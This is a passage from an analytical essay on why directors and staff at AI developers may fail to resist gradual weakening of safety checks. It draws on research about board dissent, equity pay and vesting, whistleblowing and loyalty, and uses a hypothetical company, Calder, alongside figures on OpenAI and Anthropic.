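In both models, the best board is the one that serves shareholders best. A different board may be best when its main job is to stop dangerous releases, since good business advice does not make up for a danger the directors never heard about. Such a board would depend less on the chief executive's goodwill if test results went straight to the directors, as the safety reports at Calder did before step 2.

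AI could make directors less independent of the chief executive. *Artificial Intelligence in the Boardroom* (Ferreira and Li, 2026) models a chief executive who may be unable to solve a problem alone. If he asks the board for help, he looks less able, and the board becomes more likely to replace him. A private AI adviser gives him another way to solve the problem, so he asks the board less often. Shareholders respond by choosing a friendlier board, which is less likely to dismiss him, so that he will share information again. Directors' own use of AI reverses this effect only if it improves their skills considerably more than his.

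This theoretical result concerns business problems, not safety. Still, the imbalance could be larger at an AI developer, where the chief executive may have unreleased models and staff who know how to use them most effectively.

### How often directors say no

Board meetings are normally private, but Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach (2011), in *What do Boards Really Do?*, obtained the complete minutes of eleven Israeli companies in which the government held a large stake. The minutes covered one year per company between 2007 and 2009, with 155 board meetings and, at nine of the companies, 247 committee meetings. The boards went against the chief executive's proposal, wholly or partly, in 2.5% of all decisions and in 1% of those on business matters. In 99% of decisions they were given a single proposal, which they could only accept or reject.

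Sometimes a major decision never reached the board as a proposal. When one company had to replace an important strategic partner, the chief executive kept the directors informed about the negotiations, chose the new partner and then told them the result. They voted only on the legal papers, two meetings later. An AI company's board could learn about a release in the same way.

In 63% of meetings, these directors asked for more information, took an initiative of their own or departed from the chief executive's proposal. A low rate of refusal can also mean that chief executives bring only proposals they expect to pass. The minutes leave out conversations outside the boardroom, so they don't show how often a private warning stopped a proposal early.

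Government ministers, not the chief executives, had appointed these directors, and reappointment did not depend on a director's performance. Fear of losing a seat is therefore unlikely to explain most of the agreement. The directors' reliance on one person for both information and proposals seems a better explanation.

Since 2004, listed companies in China have had to disclose how their independent directors vote. In *Reputation Concerns of Independent Directors*, Jiang, Wan and Zhao found 859 proposals from 2004 to 2012 on which at least one independent director voted against or abstained. They estimate that such dissent occurred in about 0.6% of board meetings. The dissenter was alone in 597 cases, and 92% of all 859 proposals passed.

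That last figure gives a rough idea of q. If dissent caused all of the other 8% to fail, q would be 0.08, and the insider in the worked example would let even the undivided proposal pass, because 0.08 × 8 is only 0.64. The true effect of an objection could be smaller, since some of these proposals might have failed anyway. It could also be larger, because managers seem to hold back doubtful proposals when they expect resistance, and those never come to a vote. Independent directors also held only about a third of the seats on a typical Chinese board, so a board with an independent majority might block more.

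Dissent had more effect outside the boardroom. News coverage of the company rose to several times its usual level, and its share price fell by 2.0% to 2.6% on average. Banks lent the company less, and the regulator almost always opened an investigation. Compulsory disclosure made much of this possible. If a director of an AI developer votes no in a confidential meeting, outsiders won't know unless she also tells them.

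### What dissent costs a director

Jiang and colleagues also found that 10.7% of the dissenting independent directors in their sample left before their term ended, compared with 7.1% of the others. Companies reappointed 44.6% of dissenters and 55.6% of non-dissenters. Chinese directors can serve only two terms. The odds of dissenting were about a fifth lower for first-term directors, who still had a reappointment to lose, than for second-term colleagues voting on the same proposal.

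These differences do not prove that anyone lost a seat for dissenting. Over the following three years, dissenters gained an average of 0.15 more board seats at other companies than colleagues who had not dissented, and most of the benefit went to directors who were not yet well known. So c may be fairly low for a director with a future elsewhere. Jiang and colleagues found that lawyers were the most likely to dissent and heads of other companies the least likely.

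Personal obligation can also hold directors back. *Independent Directors' Dissent on Boards* (2015), another study of Chinese companies, reports that directors were more likely to dissent after the chair who had appointed them left, or during the 60 days before either the chair or the director left. In an earlier summary under the same title, Khanna and Ma (2013) suggested that China provides a lower bound for dissent, because boards there try harder to settle disagreements they would otherwise have to publish. Disclosure may therefore make dissent rarer but each instance more effective.

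Coles, Daniel and Naveen (2014), in *Co-opted Boards*, looked for signs of such obligation at American companies between 1996 and 2010. They call directors co-opted if they joined the board after the chief executive took office. On average, 47% of directors were co-opted. Boards are normally more likely to dismiss a chief executive after poor share returns, but this link was almost two-thirds weaker when co-option was one standard deviation above average, and it nearly vanished on fully co-opted boards.

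The number of formally independent directors who had joined before the chief executive mattered, while the overall share of independent directors explained little. Coles and colleagues had to guess which departures were dismissals, so they counted every chief executive who left before the age of 60 as dismissed. Co-option also rises with a chief executive's years in office, but the main result held after most of their adjustments for this.

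By this measure, a founder who stays on as chief executive will almost inevitably have a co-opted board, because nearly every director joins after the founder takes the job. The measure can mislead, though, because it would count even directors elected by Anthropic's trust as co-opted. If directors mainly feel obliged to whoever appointed them, as the Chinese evidence suggests, an outside appointing body should help.

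Co-opted boards may weaken outside checks too. Miah and Hasan (2025) argue in *How Co-Opted Boards Lead to Anti-Takeover Provisions* that such boards adopt takeover defences, which protect managers from market discipline. But *The bright side of co-opted boards* links them to more innovation, and its evidence on patents and citations suggests that managers take more risks when they fear dismissal less. The leaders of an AI developer could honestly give this as a reason for wanting a friendly board, but such a board would also protect a chief executive who took risks with safety.

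### Dismissal and resignation

Boards rarely fire chief executives. Taylor (2010), in *Why Are CEOs Rarely Fired?*, estimated that the average board behaves as if replacing the chief executive would cost shareholders at least $200 million. Knowledge at Wharton explains that the model includes direct costs, such as severance pay, and costs that directors feel but shareholders do not, such as losing a personal relationship. The direct costs resemble L, and the personal ones resemble c. Taylor concluded that the personal costs were most of the total, and that removing them would raise shareholder value by 3% if nothing else changed.

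Taylor's estimate depends on how often boards dismiss chief executives, and public records miss some dismissals. Four of the eleven Israeli companies replaced their chief executive or began to do so during the year Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach studied. In at least two of these cases, the board forced the chief executive out, but the departure could have looked voluntary from outside. Boards may therefore be somewhat less reluctant to dismiss chief executives than Taylor's $200 million estimate suggests.

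Dismissing the chief executive is still a poor way to stop gradual erosion, because it harms the project just as much when the step is small. Suppose a director can stop one of the ten steps only by dismissing the chief executive, and doing so would harm the project by 2 units. She values the check at 1 unit, so she does nothing, even if she has nothing to lose personally. A voter is in a similar position when the only way to punish a small breach is to elect the other party.

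A chief executive can put directors in this position deliberately. The boards of two of the Israeli companies wanted large cuts to the annual budget. One insisted on a new budget. The other approved the original budget after its chief executive said the board's interference came close to a vote of no confidence. Cutting the budget would then have risked losing the chief executive, which can be very disruptive, as OpenAI's board found in 2023.

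Directors can also resign. All seven independent directors of the DNA-testing company 23andMe did so together over the chief executive's plan to take the company private, according to Corporate Board Member's *Seven 23andMe Directors Resign*. Such open protest is unusual. *Independent directors skip red flag details while quitting* (Banka and Chaliawala, 2025) reported that of the more than 3,100 independent directors who left Indian listed companies early over six years, only 22 voiced disagreement with management when they resigned.

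Resignation can follow failed attempts to object. In *The Economics of Independent Director Exit and Voice*, Yang studied a Chinese law that raised fines for directors who fail to detect false accounts. Directors resigned more often after it took effect, especially from companies where false accounts were more likely. Dissent over financial reporting often preceded a resignation.

A director who leaves may protect her reputation and warn outsiders, but she also gives up her vote. If the chief executive influences who replaces her, the board becomes more co-opted than it was before she objected.

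## Equity, pay and career

Staff at the leading AI developers receive much of their pay in company stock, so an employee who opposes a step may put millions of dollars at risk. If she resigns or the company dismisses her, she forfeits the shares she has not yet earned. If the dispute harms the company, the shares she already owns lose value. Her stake may also bias her judgement, because anyone who profits from a project has a reason to believe its leaders are acting sensibly. In the inequality q(dM − L) > c, forfeiture and a falling share price raise c, while this bias lowers her estimate of M or raises her estimate of L.

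### Vesting, tender offers and lock-ups

Employees usually earn a stock grant gradually, a process called vesting. Many American start-ups spread a grant over four years and hold back the first quarter until the employee has worked a full year, a wait known as a cliff. Someone with an $8 million grant who leaves after eleven months gets nothing, although without the cliff she would have earned about $1.8 million.

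According to TechSpot, OpenAI made new employees wait only six months for their equity to start vesting, and then abolished the wait. Walker (2025), in *OpenAI Eliminates the 1-Year Vesting Cliff for Employees*, explained the change as a way to win scarce engineers from other laboratories. The change also lets a new employee who falls out with the leaders leave with the equity she has vested so far, though she still forfeits the rest of her grant.

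Some of the stock comes as options, which are rights to buy shares at a fixed price. If that price is $3 and the shares trade at $83, each option is worth $80.

Employees of a private company can't easily sell even their vested shares. Some companies therefore arrange tender offers, in which investors or the company itself buy shares from staff at a set price. The company decides who may take part. OpenAI opened its 2025 sale to current and former employees with at least two years' service (Fortune, 2025), so an objector who had left after eighteen months could not have sold.

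After a company lists on a stock exchange, a lock-up stops insiders from selling their shares for a period, so that they don't flood the market. Unlike unvested shares, locked shares still belong to an employee after she resigns, but if a dispute hurts the company during the lock-up, she can't sell them as their price falls.

### One engineer's expected loss

Consider an engineer at Calder who is two years into a four-year grant worth $8 million. Half of it has vested. She sold $1 million of that in a tender offer and holds the other $3 million in shares. If she left, she would forfeit the unvested $4 million, and another employer would give her $2.5 million in stock over the next two years, so leaving would cost her $1.5 million.

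If objecting to step 3, the waiver of the danger threshold, raises her chance of losing her job by 20 percentage points, her expected loss from forfeiture is 0.2 × $1.5 million, or $300,000.

Suppose there is also a one in five chance that the dispute becomes public and the share price falls by 2.5%, about as much as share prices fell when independent directors in China dissented. The expected fall is 0.5%. It applies to the $3 million in shares she holds and the $3.2 million in unvested stock she can still expect to receive (80% of $4 million). This adds $31,000 to her expected loss, for a total of $331,000.

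These figures are hypothetical. Forfeiture makes up about nine tenths of the total, which would rise to $831,000 if the other employer offered no stock. Legal protection against retaliation, where it exists, would reduce the 20 points.

This calculation leaves out how her stake may affect her opinion of step 3. Whether to waive a threshold because a rival is about to release a similar model is a matter of judgement, and waiving it is much better for her finances. She may, without being dishonest, look harder for flaws in the case against the waiver than in the case for it. In the earlier example of an undivided proposal, the insider put the harm to the project from blocking the change at 2. If she came to put it at 5, her expected gain from objecting would fall from 1.6 to 1, and she would stay silent, while any approval she expressed would be sincere.

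This kind of bias is hard to measure. Employees with larger stakes may defend the leaders more, but people who already trust the leaders are also more likely to keep their shares.

### What staff at OpenAI and Anthropic hold

OpenAI's stock-based pay averaged $1.5 million per employee in 2025, across about 4,000 people, according to a Wall Street Journal analysis reported by Fortune (2026). Chief executive Sam Altman had no equity and a salary of about $76,000. OpenAI's staff therefore had a much more direct financial stake in the company's value than Altman, whose decisions they might have to oppose. TechSpot put OpenAI's projected pay costs for the year at 46% of revenue. Stock-based pay was 15% of revenue at Google and 6% at Facebook before they went public.

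OpenAI's staff have had several chances to sell their stock. They sold $1.5 billion in 2024 and about $6.6 billion in October 2025, when buyers including SoftBank and Thrive Capital valued the company at $500 billion, according to RTÉ's *OpenAI hits $500 billion valuation after share sale*. In August 2026, OpenAI itself bought about $7 billion of shares from current and former employees at a valuation of $852 billion, according to *传OpenAI回购70亿美元员工持股为潜在IPO做准备 估值维持8520亿美元* (2026), from the Chinese financial news site 金融界. Even before that purchase, staff at OpenAI and Anthropic had cashed out $14 billion through tender offers, according to Wilson (2026), *AI liquidity*.

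Many employees chose not to sell their shares. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI's staff sold well under the $10 billion or more that the company allowed in October 2025. Anthropic's staff sale in early 2026 also fell short of the $5 billion to $6 billion that investors reportedly wanted to buy. 金融界 suggests that some employees expected a better price after the listing. They had good financial reasons to wait, but waiting left more of their wealth dependent on the company.

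Anthropic listed on 19 November 2026 at $83 a share. Its employees held about 1.8 billion options with an average exercise price of $2.91 and more than 1.1 billion other stock awards, according to Cameron (2026), in *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic’s record IPO*. At that share price, the options were worth about $144 billion and the other awards at least $91 billion. Fore (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO is set to make the average employee*, gives a similar total of $232 billion, or roughly $44 million for each of 5,300 employees.

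That average is a poor guide to what a typical employee has. Cameron cites an estimate that about 600 early employees have more than $100 million and up to 2,800 people have more than $10 million, which would leave nearly half the staff below $10 million. If former employees hold some of the stock, the average for current staff is lower too. The estimates also don't separate vested from unvested stock, so they don't show how much anyone would forfeit by leaving.

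Most of this wealth was not yet cash. Employees other than the founders could sell up to 10% of their stock on the first trading day and another 35% after the company reports its 2026 results, according to Fore. MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026) reports that staff and directors could sell 315 million shares on the first day. Further batches, which include other holders' shares, come out of lock-up between 15 December and 2 February, and about 1.7 billion more shares follow the annual results. An employee with $10 million in vested stock could sell $1 million on the first day and $3.5 million after the results, if the price stayed at $83.

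The price closed at $97.17 on the first day and $88.30 on the second. That one-day fall reduced the value of the staff's 2.9 billion options and awards by about $26 billion, and was more than three times the 2.5% fall in the engineer's calculation. When the price moves this much anyway, an employee may find it hard to believe that her own objection would noticeably affect her wealth. Forfeiture is easier to foresee, because her contract specifies how much she would lose.

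### Options and silence in ordinary companies

An employee who discovers false accounts faces a similar choice. Misreporting usually inflates the share price, so anyone with stock options gains while it continues. *Rank and file employees and the discovery of misreporting* (Call, Kedia and Rajgopal, 2016) examines whether managers use options to discourage ordinary employees from exposing the misreporting.

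Posner (2016), a lawyer, summarizes a study of 784 shareholder class actions against 663 companies between 1996 and 2011. Companies granted more options to ordinary employees while they were misreporting than they did in other years, and more than companies in a control group did. The grants averaged 2.49% of shares outstanding, compared with 1.62% in the control group. Fortune (2017) reported a smaller increase of 14% during periods of alleged misreporting. Among the misreporting companies, those that granted more options were less likely to face whistleblower allegations.

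This pattern fits the idea that options keep employees silent, but it also fits other explanations. A company with an inflated share price has a reason to pay people in shares whether or not it fears whistleblowers. Fast-growing companies may both rely on options and attract more lawsuits. Comparing a company with itself in other years controls for its fixed traits, but not for changes that coincide with the misreporting. *Discussion of: Rank and file employees and the discovery of misreporting*, a published reply from Berkeley, calls the evidence "largely circumstantial and puzzling in several respects".

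The study may also understate the effect, because every company in its sample had been sued. It therefore misses any company where silence kept the misreporting secret.

*Rank and File Equity Compensation and Earnings Management* (Holderness, Huffman and Lewis-Western, 2019) found that when companies increased ordinary employees' options, they also did more to manage their reported earnings, through real business decisions such as when to spend or sell rather than through accounting estimates. The paper tested two other explanations, a shortage of cash and an overvalued share price, and neither explained the link. The link was stronger where the options gave employees a larger incentive and weaker where outsiders monitored the company closely. The researchers' summary on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, *How Rank and File Equity Compensation Affects Earnings Management* (2019), adds that monitors seem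 to watch financial reporting more closely when ordinary employees receive large grants.

This makes it more plausible that stock changes conduct, although the options were not assigned at random. It also suggests that staff with options may do more than keep quiet, since ordinary employees carry out many of the business decisions involved.

Stock could plausibly encourage whistleblowing. Long-term shareholders benefit if somebody stops a fraud before it grows, so an employee who has to hold her shares for years should want it exposed early. *How Stock Options Influence Whistleblowing Intentions* presents this argument but also cites evidence against it, including a 2018 study by Rose, Brink and Norman that found less whistleblowing among people with unrestricted stock. If restrictions make the difference, a long lock-up could have some value for safety. An engineer who can't sell for a year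 has a financial incentive to care about a danger that might emerge within that year, but little financial incentive to care about one that might take ten.

The accounting studies support the claim that stock can discourage objection, but we can't infer from them how strong the effect is at an AI company. The studies concern conduct that is usually illegal, whereas the steps in incremental erosion are mostly lawful and easier to excuse, which should make silence more common. But the employees in those studies rarely had enough money to stop working, and hundreds of Anthropic's employees probably do.

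### Auditors and rewards for whistleblowers

*Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2009) examined all reported frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. People were significantly more likely to expose a fraud if they had access to information or could earn a reward. Concern for reputation generally had little effect, except among journalists covering large cases.

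An earlier version of the paper, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2007), gives the share of frauds that each group revealed:

| Who revealed the fraud | Share of cases |
| --- | --- |
| Employees | 19% |
| Industry regulators | 16% |
| Auditors | 14% |
| Media | 14% |
| Securities and Exchange Commission | 6% |

Auditors revealed fewer frauds than employees did, even though examining a company's accounts is their job. Auditors have a conflict of interest, because the company they examine pays them and can replace them. But the table doesn't prove that this conflict made them lenient, since managers also hide from auditors evidence that employees see every day.

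Before the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 tightened the rules on auditing and corporate accounts, people with an official duty to look for fraud discovered 35% of cases. Afterwards they discovered slightly more than half. Reducing auditors' conflicts of interest may have helped, but the law also changed many other things. A safety evaluator whose pay depends on the developer is in much the same position as an auditor, and an AI company's own safety staff usually hold its stock as well.

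The evidence on rewards is more encouraging. American law lets a private citizen sue on the government's behalf over a fraud against it and keep part of the money recovered. Dyck and colleagues found that such rewards affected whether people exposed frauds and did not produce more frivolous suits. States adopted similar laws at different times between 1987 and 2010. Chicago Booth's *Do Corporate Whistle-Blower Laws Actually Deter Fraud?* describes research by Heemin Lee, who compared companies that became exposed to these laws with companies that were not exposed. The laws appeared to deter fraud. This is better evidence of cause than the option studies provide, because managers did not choose when their state would pass a law.

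Rewards of this kind would do little against the steps at Calder, because the steps are lawful and restoring a safety committee's veto recovers no money. But Calder could pay its own rewards. If the engineer had a one in five chance of earning $2 million for an objection that the safety committee upheld, her expected reward of $400,000 would exceed her expected loss of $331,000. After step 4, though, the committee no longer hears objections, and the chief executive would have little reason to let anyone reward them. The company would have to set up the reward while an independent body could still award it.

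### When money frees an objector

Money can also make people more willing to object. Someone who has already sold $20 million of stock doesn't need her next grant, and someone with rare skills can find another job within days. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) reported that competition for the most sought-after researchers had driven their pay into the hundreds of millions of dollars and given them "enormous leverage over their employers".

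Curi gives an example of this leverage. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, dropped plans to give another $25 million to a political group that favours AI development after some researchers openly criticised it. But political backlash against AI was also growing, and executives had their own reasons to change course. Soon afterwards, OpenAI dismissed three employees for allegedly mishandling sensitive information, so being hard to replace doesn't always protect people.

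The engineer's calculation shows whether money makes a person more or less free. The table applies the same probabilities to three people at Calder, two of them in two different situations. Amounts are in millions of dollars, before tax.

| Person | Cash and other savings | Vested shares held | Unvested stock | Stock from a new employer | Expected loss | Loss as share of wealth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
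| New recruit | 0.2 | 0 | 8 | 5 | 0.63 | 7.7% |
| Engineer after two years | 1 | 3 | 4 | 2.5 | 0.33 | 4.1% |
| Same engineer with a rival's offer | 1 | 3 | 4 | 6 | None; gains 0.37 | None |
| Early employee in a lock-up | 5 | 100 | 4 | 2.5 | 0.82 | 0.7% |
| Same early employee after selling $90 million | 95 | 10 | 4 | 2.5 | 0.37 | 0.3% |

The early employee in a lock-up has the most dollars at stake, mainly because a public dispute would lower the price of shares she can't sell. But her expected loss, as a fraction of her wealth, is about a tenth of the new recruit's. If she cares mainly about her standard of living, she can risk objecting much earlier than the recruit can.

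A rising share price alone doesn't make employees freer to speak up. If Calder's price doubles, the engineer's unvested stock is worth $8 million, while the other employer still offers $2.5 million. Her expected loss rises from $331,000 to about $1.16 million, or from 4.1% to 7.7% of her wealth. She is richer but has more reason to stay silent. She becomes freer to speak up only as her stock vests and she sells it.

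At Anthropic, the financial pressure not to object is probably strongest around the listing, when grants have multiplied in value and staff have sold little. It should ease during 2027 for employees who sell as their lock-ups end. New recruits will keep arriving with large unvested grants, so a company can have many newcomers who can't afford to object even when many of its veterans are wealthy enough to do so.

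Staff who could easily leave a project still may not object when its checks are weakened. A researcher with a better offer elsewhere may take it, leaving the project with one fewer person to enforce its checks. Staff who are hard to replace can also use their leverage against a check, as OpenAI's employees did in November 2023 when, while a sale of their shares was pending, they threatened to leave unless the board reinstated Altman.

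### Protected vesting and donation pledges

A company could promise that anyone who loses her job after a formal safety objection will keep vesting on the original schedule. But full protection would be too generous for the engineer. She would receive her remaining $4 million from Calder plus $2.5 million from her next employer, so being dismissed would pay better than staying. Anyone already planning to leave would have a reason to file an objection first.

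Calder would only need to make up the $1.5 million difference between the two. The engineer's expected loss would then fall from $331,000 to about $31,000. An independent body would have to decide who qualifies, because managers can always find another reason for a dismissal. Protected vesting also would not remove the bias in her judgement, since she would still profit if Calder did well.

Selling stock early and regularly reduces an employee's financial stake in the company. Before its listing, Anthropic considered requiring ordinary employees to sell through preset trading plans, according to The Standard's *Anthropic plans to publicly unveil IPO prospectus after Labor Day*. Such a plan fixes sales in advance, so an employee's savings would grow without her having to judge the company's prospects before each sale. However, she could not rush to sell just before objecting to something.

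Pledges to donate equity may make losses matter more to insiders. Anthropic's seven founders, whose stakes Fore put at about $19.9 billion each, have pledged to give away 80% of their equity. Each would still have about $4 billion, so the pledge hardly changes their personal comfort. An extra million dollars does little for a billionaire's standard of living, but it could do a great deal for a charity. A founder who plans to give the money away therefore has an unselfish reason to protect the share price, as do employees who intend to donate most of their stock.

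A pledge to donate shares weakens the donor's financial motive only if the donor gives up the shares and the charity sells them. If the charity keeps the shares, its future grants still depend on the company, and the donor may feel responsible for those grants.

Another option is to give people with no financial stake the power to enforce a check. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the trustees who elect most of its board as "financially disinterested". It also describes a special class of stock for employees other than the founders, which has no economic value and votes only on limited matters. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the terms as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the trust. If so, the trustees' independence could depend on how people with large holdings in the company vote.

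## Loyalty to the mission and its leaders

A person with no shares in an AI developer can still have a lot to lose by opposing its leaders if she believes in the project's mission. If the leaders weaken one of the project's checks, her loyalty can also keep her from seeing it as a breach.

### Loyalty to a goal, to colleagues and to a leader

An insider loyal to the goal wants the project to succeed, for example by building AI that cures diseases without endangering anyone. When a veto delays the project by six weeks, Calder counts that as six more weeks without the cures. L, the harm to the project from stopping a step, therefore looks larger to her than to a colleague who is there for the salary.

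Loyalty to colleagues mainly raises c, the personal cost of objecting. An insider's objection might delay the release of a team led by a friend who has worked weekends for months, and it could sour the friendship whether or not it succeeds.

Loyalty to a leader is strongest when insiders think that only he can reach the goal. Blocking his proposal then seems to put the whole project at risk, because he might resign. Trust in him also makes giving him more power look harmless. If insiders expect him to decide as well as the committee would, the breach seems small to them. But they may be wrong about him, and his successor will inherit the same powers.

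In the earlier example, where q = 0.2, d = 1, M = 10, L = 2 and c = 1, the insider objected to one large proposal. Any of these loyalties could keep that insider from objecting. The changes in the table are again hypothetical.

| Loyal to | What changes | Expected gain from objecting | Personal cost | Does she object? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing in particular | Nothing | 1.6 | 1 | Yes |
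| The goal | Harm to the project matters three times as much to her (L = 6) | 0.8 | 1 | No |
| Her colleagues | Upsetting them doubles her personal cost (c = 2) | 1.6 | 2 | No |
| The leader | More power for him seems half as bad (M = 5) | 0.6 | 1 | No |

Each of these people could still object if doing so harmed them less, because they all expect some gain from objecting. Reducing that harm would not lead an insider to object if her loyalty has made her approve of the step.

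### When supporters see no breach

So far the insider has recognised a breach and weighed it against something else. In *Rationalizing Democracy*, the political scientist Suthan Krishnarajan argues that people usually avoid this uncomfortable choice by adjusting their idea of what is democratic until the politician they agree with no longer seems to be breaking a rule.

In October and November 2020, Krishnarajan showed about 3,300 Americans four short descriptions of something an unnamed senator had done or proposed. Each description was randomly assigned a left-wing or right-wing policy and ordinary or undemocratic behaviour. In one ordinary version, the senator hosted a dinner for a group that wants less immigration. In the undemocratic version, the senator also promised the group a veto over immigration laws in return for campaign donations. Respondents first said whether they approved,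 which let them express their feelings about the policy. Then they said whether the behaviour made the country more or less democratic.

Among left-wing respondents, 62% considered undemocratic behaviour highly undemocratic when it served a right-wing policy, but 36% did when it served a left-wing one. Among right-wing respondents, the figures were 51% for left-wing policies and 27% for right-wing ones. Nearly half of each camp also thought that ordinary behaviour by the other side made the country much less democratic. Krishnarajan estimates that two thirds of respondents rated an undemocratic act for a policy they liked as at least as democratic as an ordinary act for a policy they disliked.

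The respondents' written explanations suggest how they rationalised the breach. Some ignored it and wrote about the policy, such as taxes or immigration, which Krishnarajan calls democratic transmission. In democratic elevation, people ask whether an act is good for the country instead of whether it follows the rules. Respondents who did not rationalise wrote more often about votes, protest and freedom.

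The two camps disagreed more about blatant breaches, such as a ten-year ban on union leaders running for Congress, than about smaller ones, such as keeping hostile newspapers out of a press conference. So people can rationalise even blatant breaches. The comparison is loose, though, because the blatant breaches were all proposals and the smaller ones were all actions.

In February 2021, Krishnarajan repeated the main parts of the experiment with more than 28,000 people in 22 democracies, including the United States. The pattern held in most of these countries. In most, more than half of the people who agreed with the policy did not recognise the breach. Israel showed no consistent pattern, and the results for right-wing respondents in Taiwan and Tunisia were not statistically significant. The finding is therefore not limited to one American election, although the same researcher ran both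 rounds with the same descriptions.

*The Americas* (2021) reports more hopeful results. In survey experiments in Argentina, Brazil, Mexico and the United States, strong majorities recognised violations of democratic principles, and only 10% to 35% of people supported efforts to erode democracy. Graham and Svolik's respondents had also recognised most breaches when they rated them in a list. These results conflict with Krishnarajan's less than they seem to, because Krishnarajan's respondents also rated undemocratic acts as worse than ordinary ones on average. But they became much more lenient when the act served a policy they wanted, so people can know a rule and still miss a breach of it when they like the result.

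Leaders' explanations may matter less than expected. In *The Americas*, the reasons incumbents gave for antidemocratic actions had little effect on how people saw them. Loyal people may supply their own reasons. Explanations could matter more for small preparatory steps, which Americans have found less threatening when politicians from their own party presented them as good for democracy.

Somebody could test whether Calder's staff recognize the breach in step 5 by describing it to them as a change at another company. If they call it a power grab there but good management at Calder, and can't name a relevant difference between the two companies, loyalty has probably affected their judgment.

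### Different ideas of what the rules require

Some people disagree about what counts as a breach even when no politician they like is involved. Grossman, Kronick and colleagues (2022), in *The Majoritarian Threat to Liberal Democracy*, argue that many voters are majoritarian, meaning they regard whatever a popularly elected leader does as inherently democratic, even when it undermines liberal democracy, in which courts and individual rights limit what a majority can do. Two survey experiments supported this claim. A majoritarian voter can support such a leader without giving up a democratic principle or rationalizing a breach, because by her own standard the leader has done nothing wrong.

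An experiment in Poland in summer 2021 tested how much such ideas affect people's choices. By then, the Law and Justice government had remodelled the courts and brought public media under its control. The 1,979 respondents rated how essential various features were to democracy, and each judged twelve pairs of invented parliamentary candidates. Liberal candidates wanted the parties to agree on judges and public media to report independently. Majoritarian candidates wanted the government to pick the judges and public media to justify its policies. Authoritarian candidates wanted the ruling party's leader to pick the judges and public media to defend the government against criticism.

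Respondents with a more liberal idea of democracy punished non-liberal candidates more. Support for a liberal candidate over a consistently non-liberal one was about 25% higher among the most liberal respondents than among the least liberal. More liberal respondents were also more willing to abandon their own party's candidate for a liberal opponent. Respondents with majoritarian ideas were more favourable to candidates who wanted political control of the courts, but not to those who wanted political control of public media, so the experiment only partly confirms what Grossman and colleagues found. People with a weak attachment to liberal democracy mostly gave less weight to whether candidates were democratic, rather than seeking out undemocratic ones.

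Party preference explained less than 4% of the differences in how respondents understood democracy. A separate survey found no sign that Law and Justice supporters became more majoritarian or authoritarian after their party took office in 2015. People therefore don't simply adopt whatever idea of democracy suits their side, though they may still apply a stable idea loosely when they judge a particular case. The experiment could not assign ideas of democracy at random, so something else about these respondents may explain part of the result.

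Holding office doesn't seem to make people less willing to entrench their own party's power. In *Elitism versus Populism*, Bram (2025) ran five experiments with local politicians, state legislators and members of the public, and found a similar willingness in all these groups. Legislators resemble directors more closely than voters do, because they can enforce checks themselves.

### A check that exists to serve the mission

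Many voters value free elections partly for their own sake, but few people value a safety committee that way. Calder's founders created their committee to keep dangerous models away from the public. An insider can reasonably conclude that the committee's veto should be overridden whenever it obstructs the mission it was meant to serve.

This gives her a respectable reason to accept each step. When the chief executive wants to release a model over the committee's objection, she asks whether the release would help the mission, not whether he has the authority. Her reasoning is very close to democratic elevation. If she also believes he understands the mission better than anyone else, she resembles a majoritarian voter. She takes his decision as proof of what the mission requires and concludes that a committee that disagrees with him has misunderstood it.

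Sometimes the chief executive will be right that a check is in the way. A test that produces mostly false alarms delays useful models without protecting anybody, and it would be foolish to keep it out of respect for the rules. But a check matters most when the people it constrains are sure it is in the way. If they can set it aside whenever they believe that, it will stop them only when they would have stopped anyway. Someone else has to decide whether the check still serves its purpose, preferably before a release depends on the answer.

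### Misconduct for the organisation's benefit

Loyal employees sometimes act unethically to help their employer. In *Unethical Behavior in the Name of the Company*, Umphress, Bingham and Mitchell (2010) call this unethical pro-organizational behavior and examine it in two field studies. According to KSL's *Professor*, employees were more likely to do this if they felt strongly committed to their company and also believed in repaying good treatment with extra effort. Commitment alone may therefore not be enough to cause it. An AI developer that treats its staff exceptionally well could strengthen both attitudes.

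John Bingham, one of the three researchers, warned that very conscientious employees are among those most likely to justify unethical acts, because they believe in the company. He told BYU News that Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001 after an accounting fraud, was a "high-mission, strong-values organization". Enron shows that misconduct can occur despite a strong mission, though one company can't prove that a strong mission causes it.

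*When Employees Do Bad Things for Good Reasons* proposes that people overlook the moral content of what they do, a process it calls neutralization. An engineer who leaves a worrying test result out of a report might think of the omission as avoiding confusion before a launch. The paper offers this as theory, but Krishnarajan's respondents did something similar when they wrote about immigration and ignored the bribe.

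Both field studies by Umphress and colleagues supported the combined effect of commitment and reciprocity. However, the same team ran both, and researchers cannot randomly assign employees a level of loyalty. *Where there is light, there is dark*, a review of the harms of identifying strongly with an employer, warns that people who over-identify may suppress their own dissent. Its evidence on unethical behaviour includes the same 2010 paper, so it is not a separate replication. Still, tolerating a lawful rule change is a much smaller step for a loyal person than deceiving a customer, so if loyalty can lead people to deceive customers, it could plausibly lead more of them to let a rule change pass.

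### Loyalty against fairness

Dungan, Waytz and Young (2014), in *Corruption in the Context of Moral Trade-offs*, describe decisions such as keeping quiet about a colleague's misconduct as a conflict between two moral demands, fairness to everyone and loyalty to one's own group. An employee who keeps quiet may not think she is choosing wrong over right.

The same researchers had already tested this in experiments. Waytz, Dungan and Young (2013), in *The whistleblower's dilemma and the fairness–loyalty tradeoff*, asked 142 online workers to write short essays on why justice matters more than loyalty, or the reverse. The workers then rated how likely they would be to report seven offences, from taking a dollar out of a tip jar to a fatal stabbing. On a seven-point scale, those who had argued for justice averaged 4.98 and those who had argued for loyalty averaged 4.47. The essays made the most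 difference when the offender was a close friend or relative, and no detectable difference when the offender was a stranger.

Waytz and colleagues repeated the experiment with 151 people, presenting the essay and the questions as separate studies so that participants were less likely to guess the purpose. The gap narrowed to 4.67 versus 4.30. In another experiment, 157 people saw sloppy work supposedly done by a fellow worker and could recommend blocking that person from future studies. Those who had written about fairness were again more willing to report the worker, by 4.36 to 3.72.

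The effect appeared several times, but only in small samples and in experiments by the same team. These experiments also measured the effect of an essay over a few minutes, which may differ from the effect of years inside a company.

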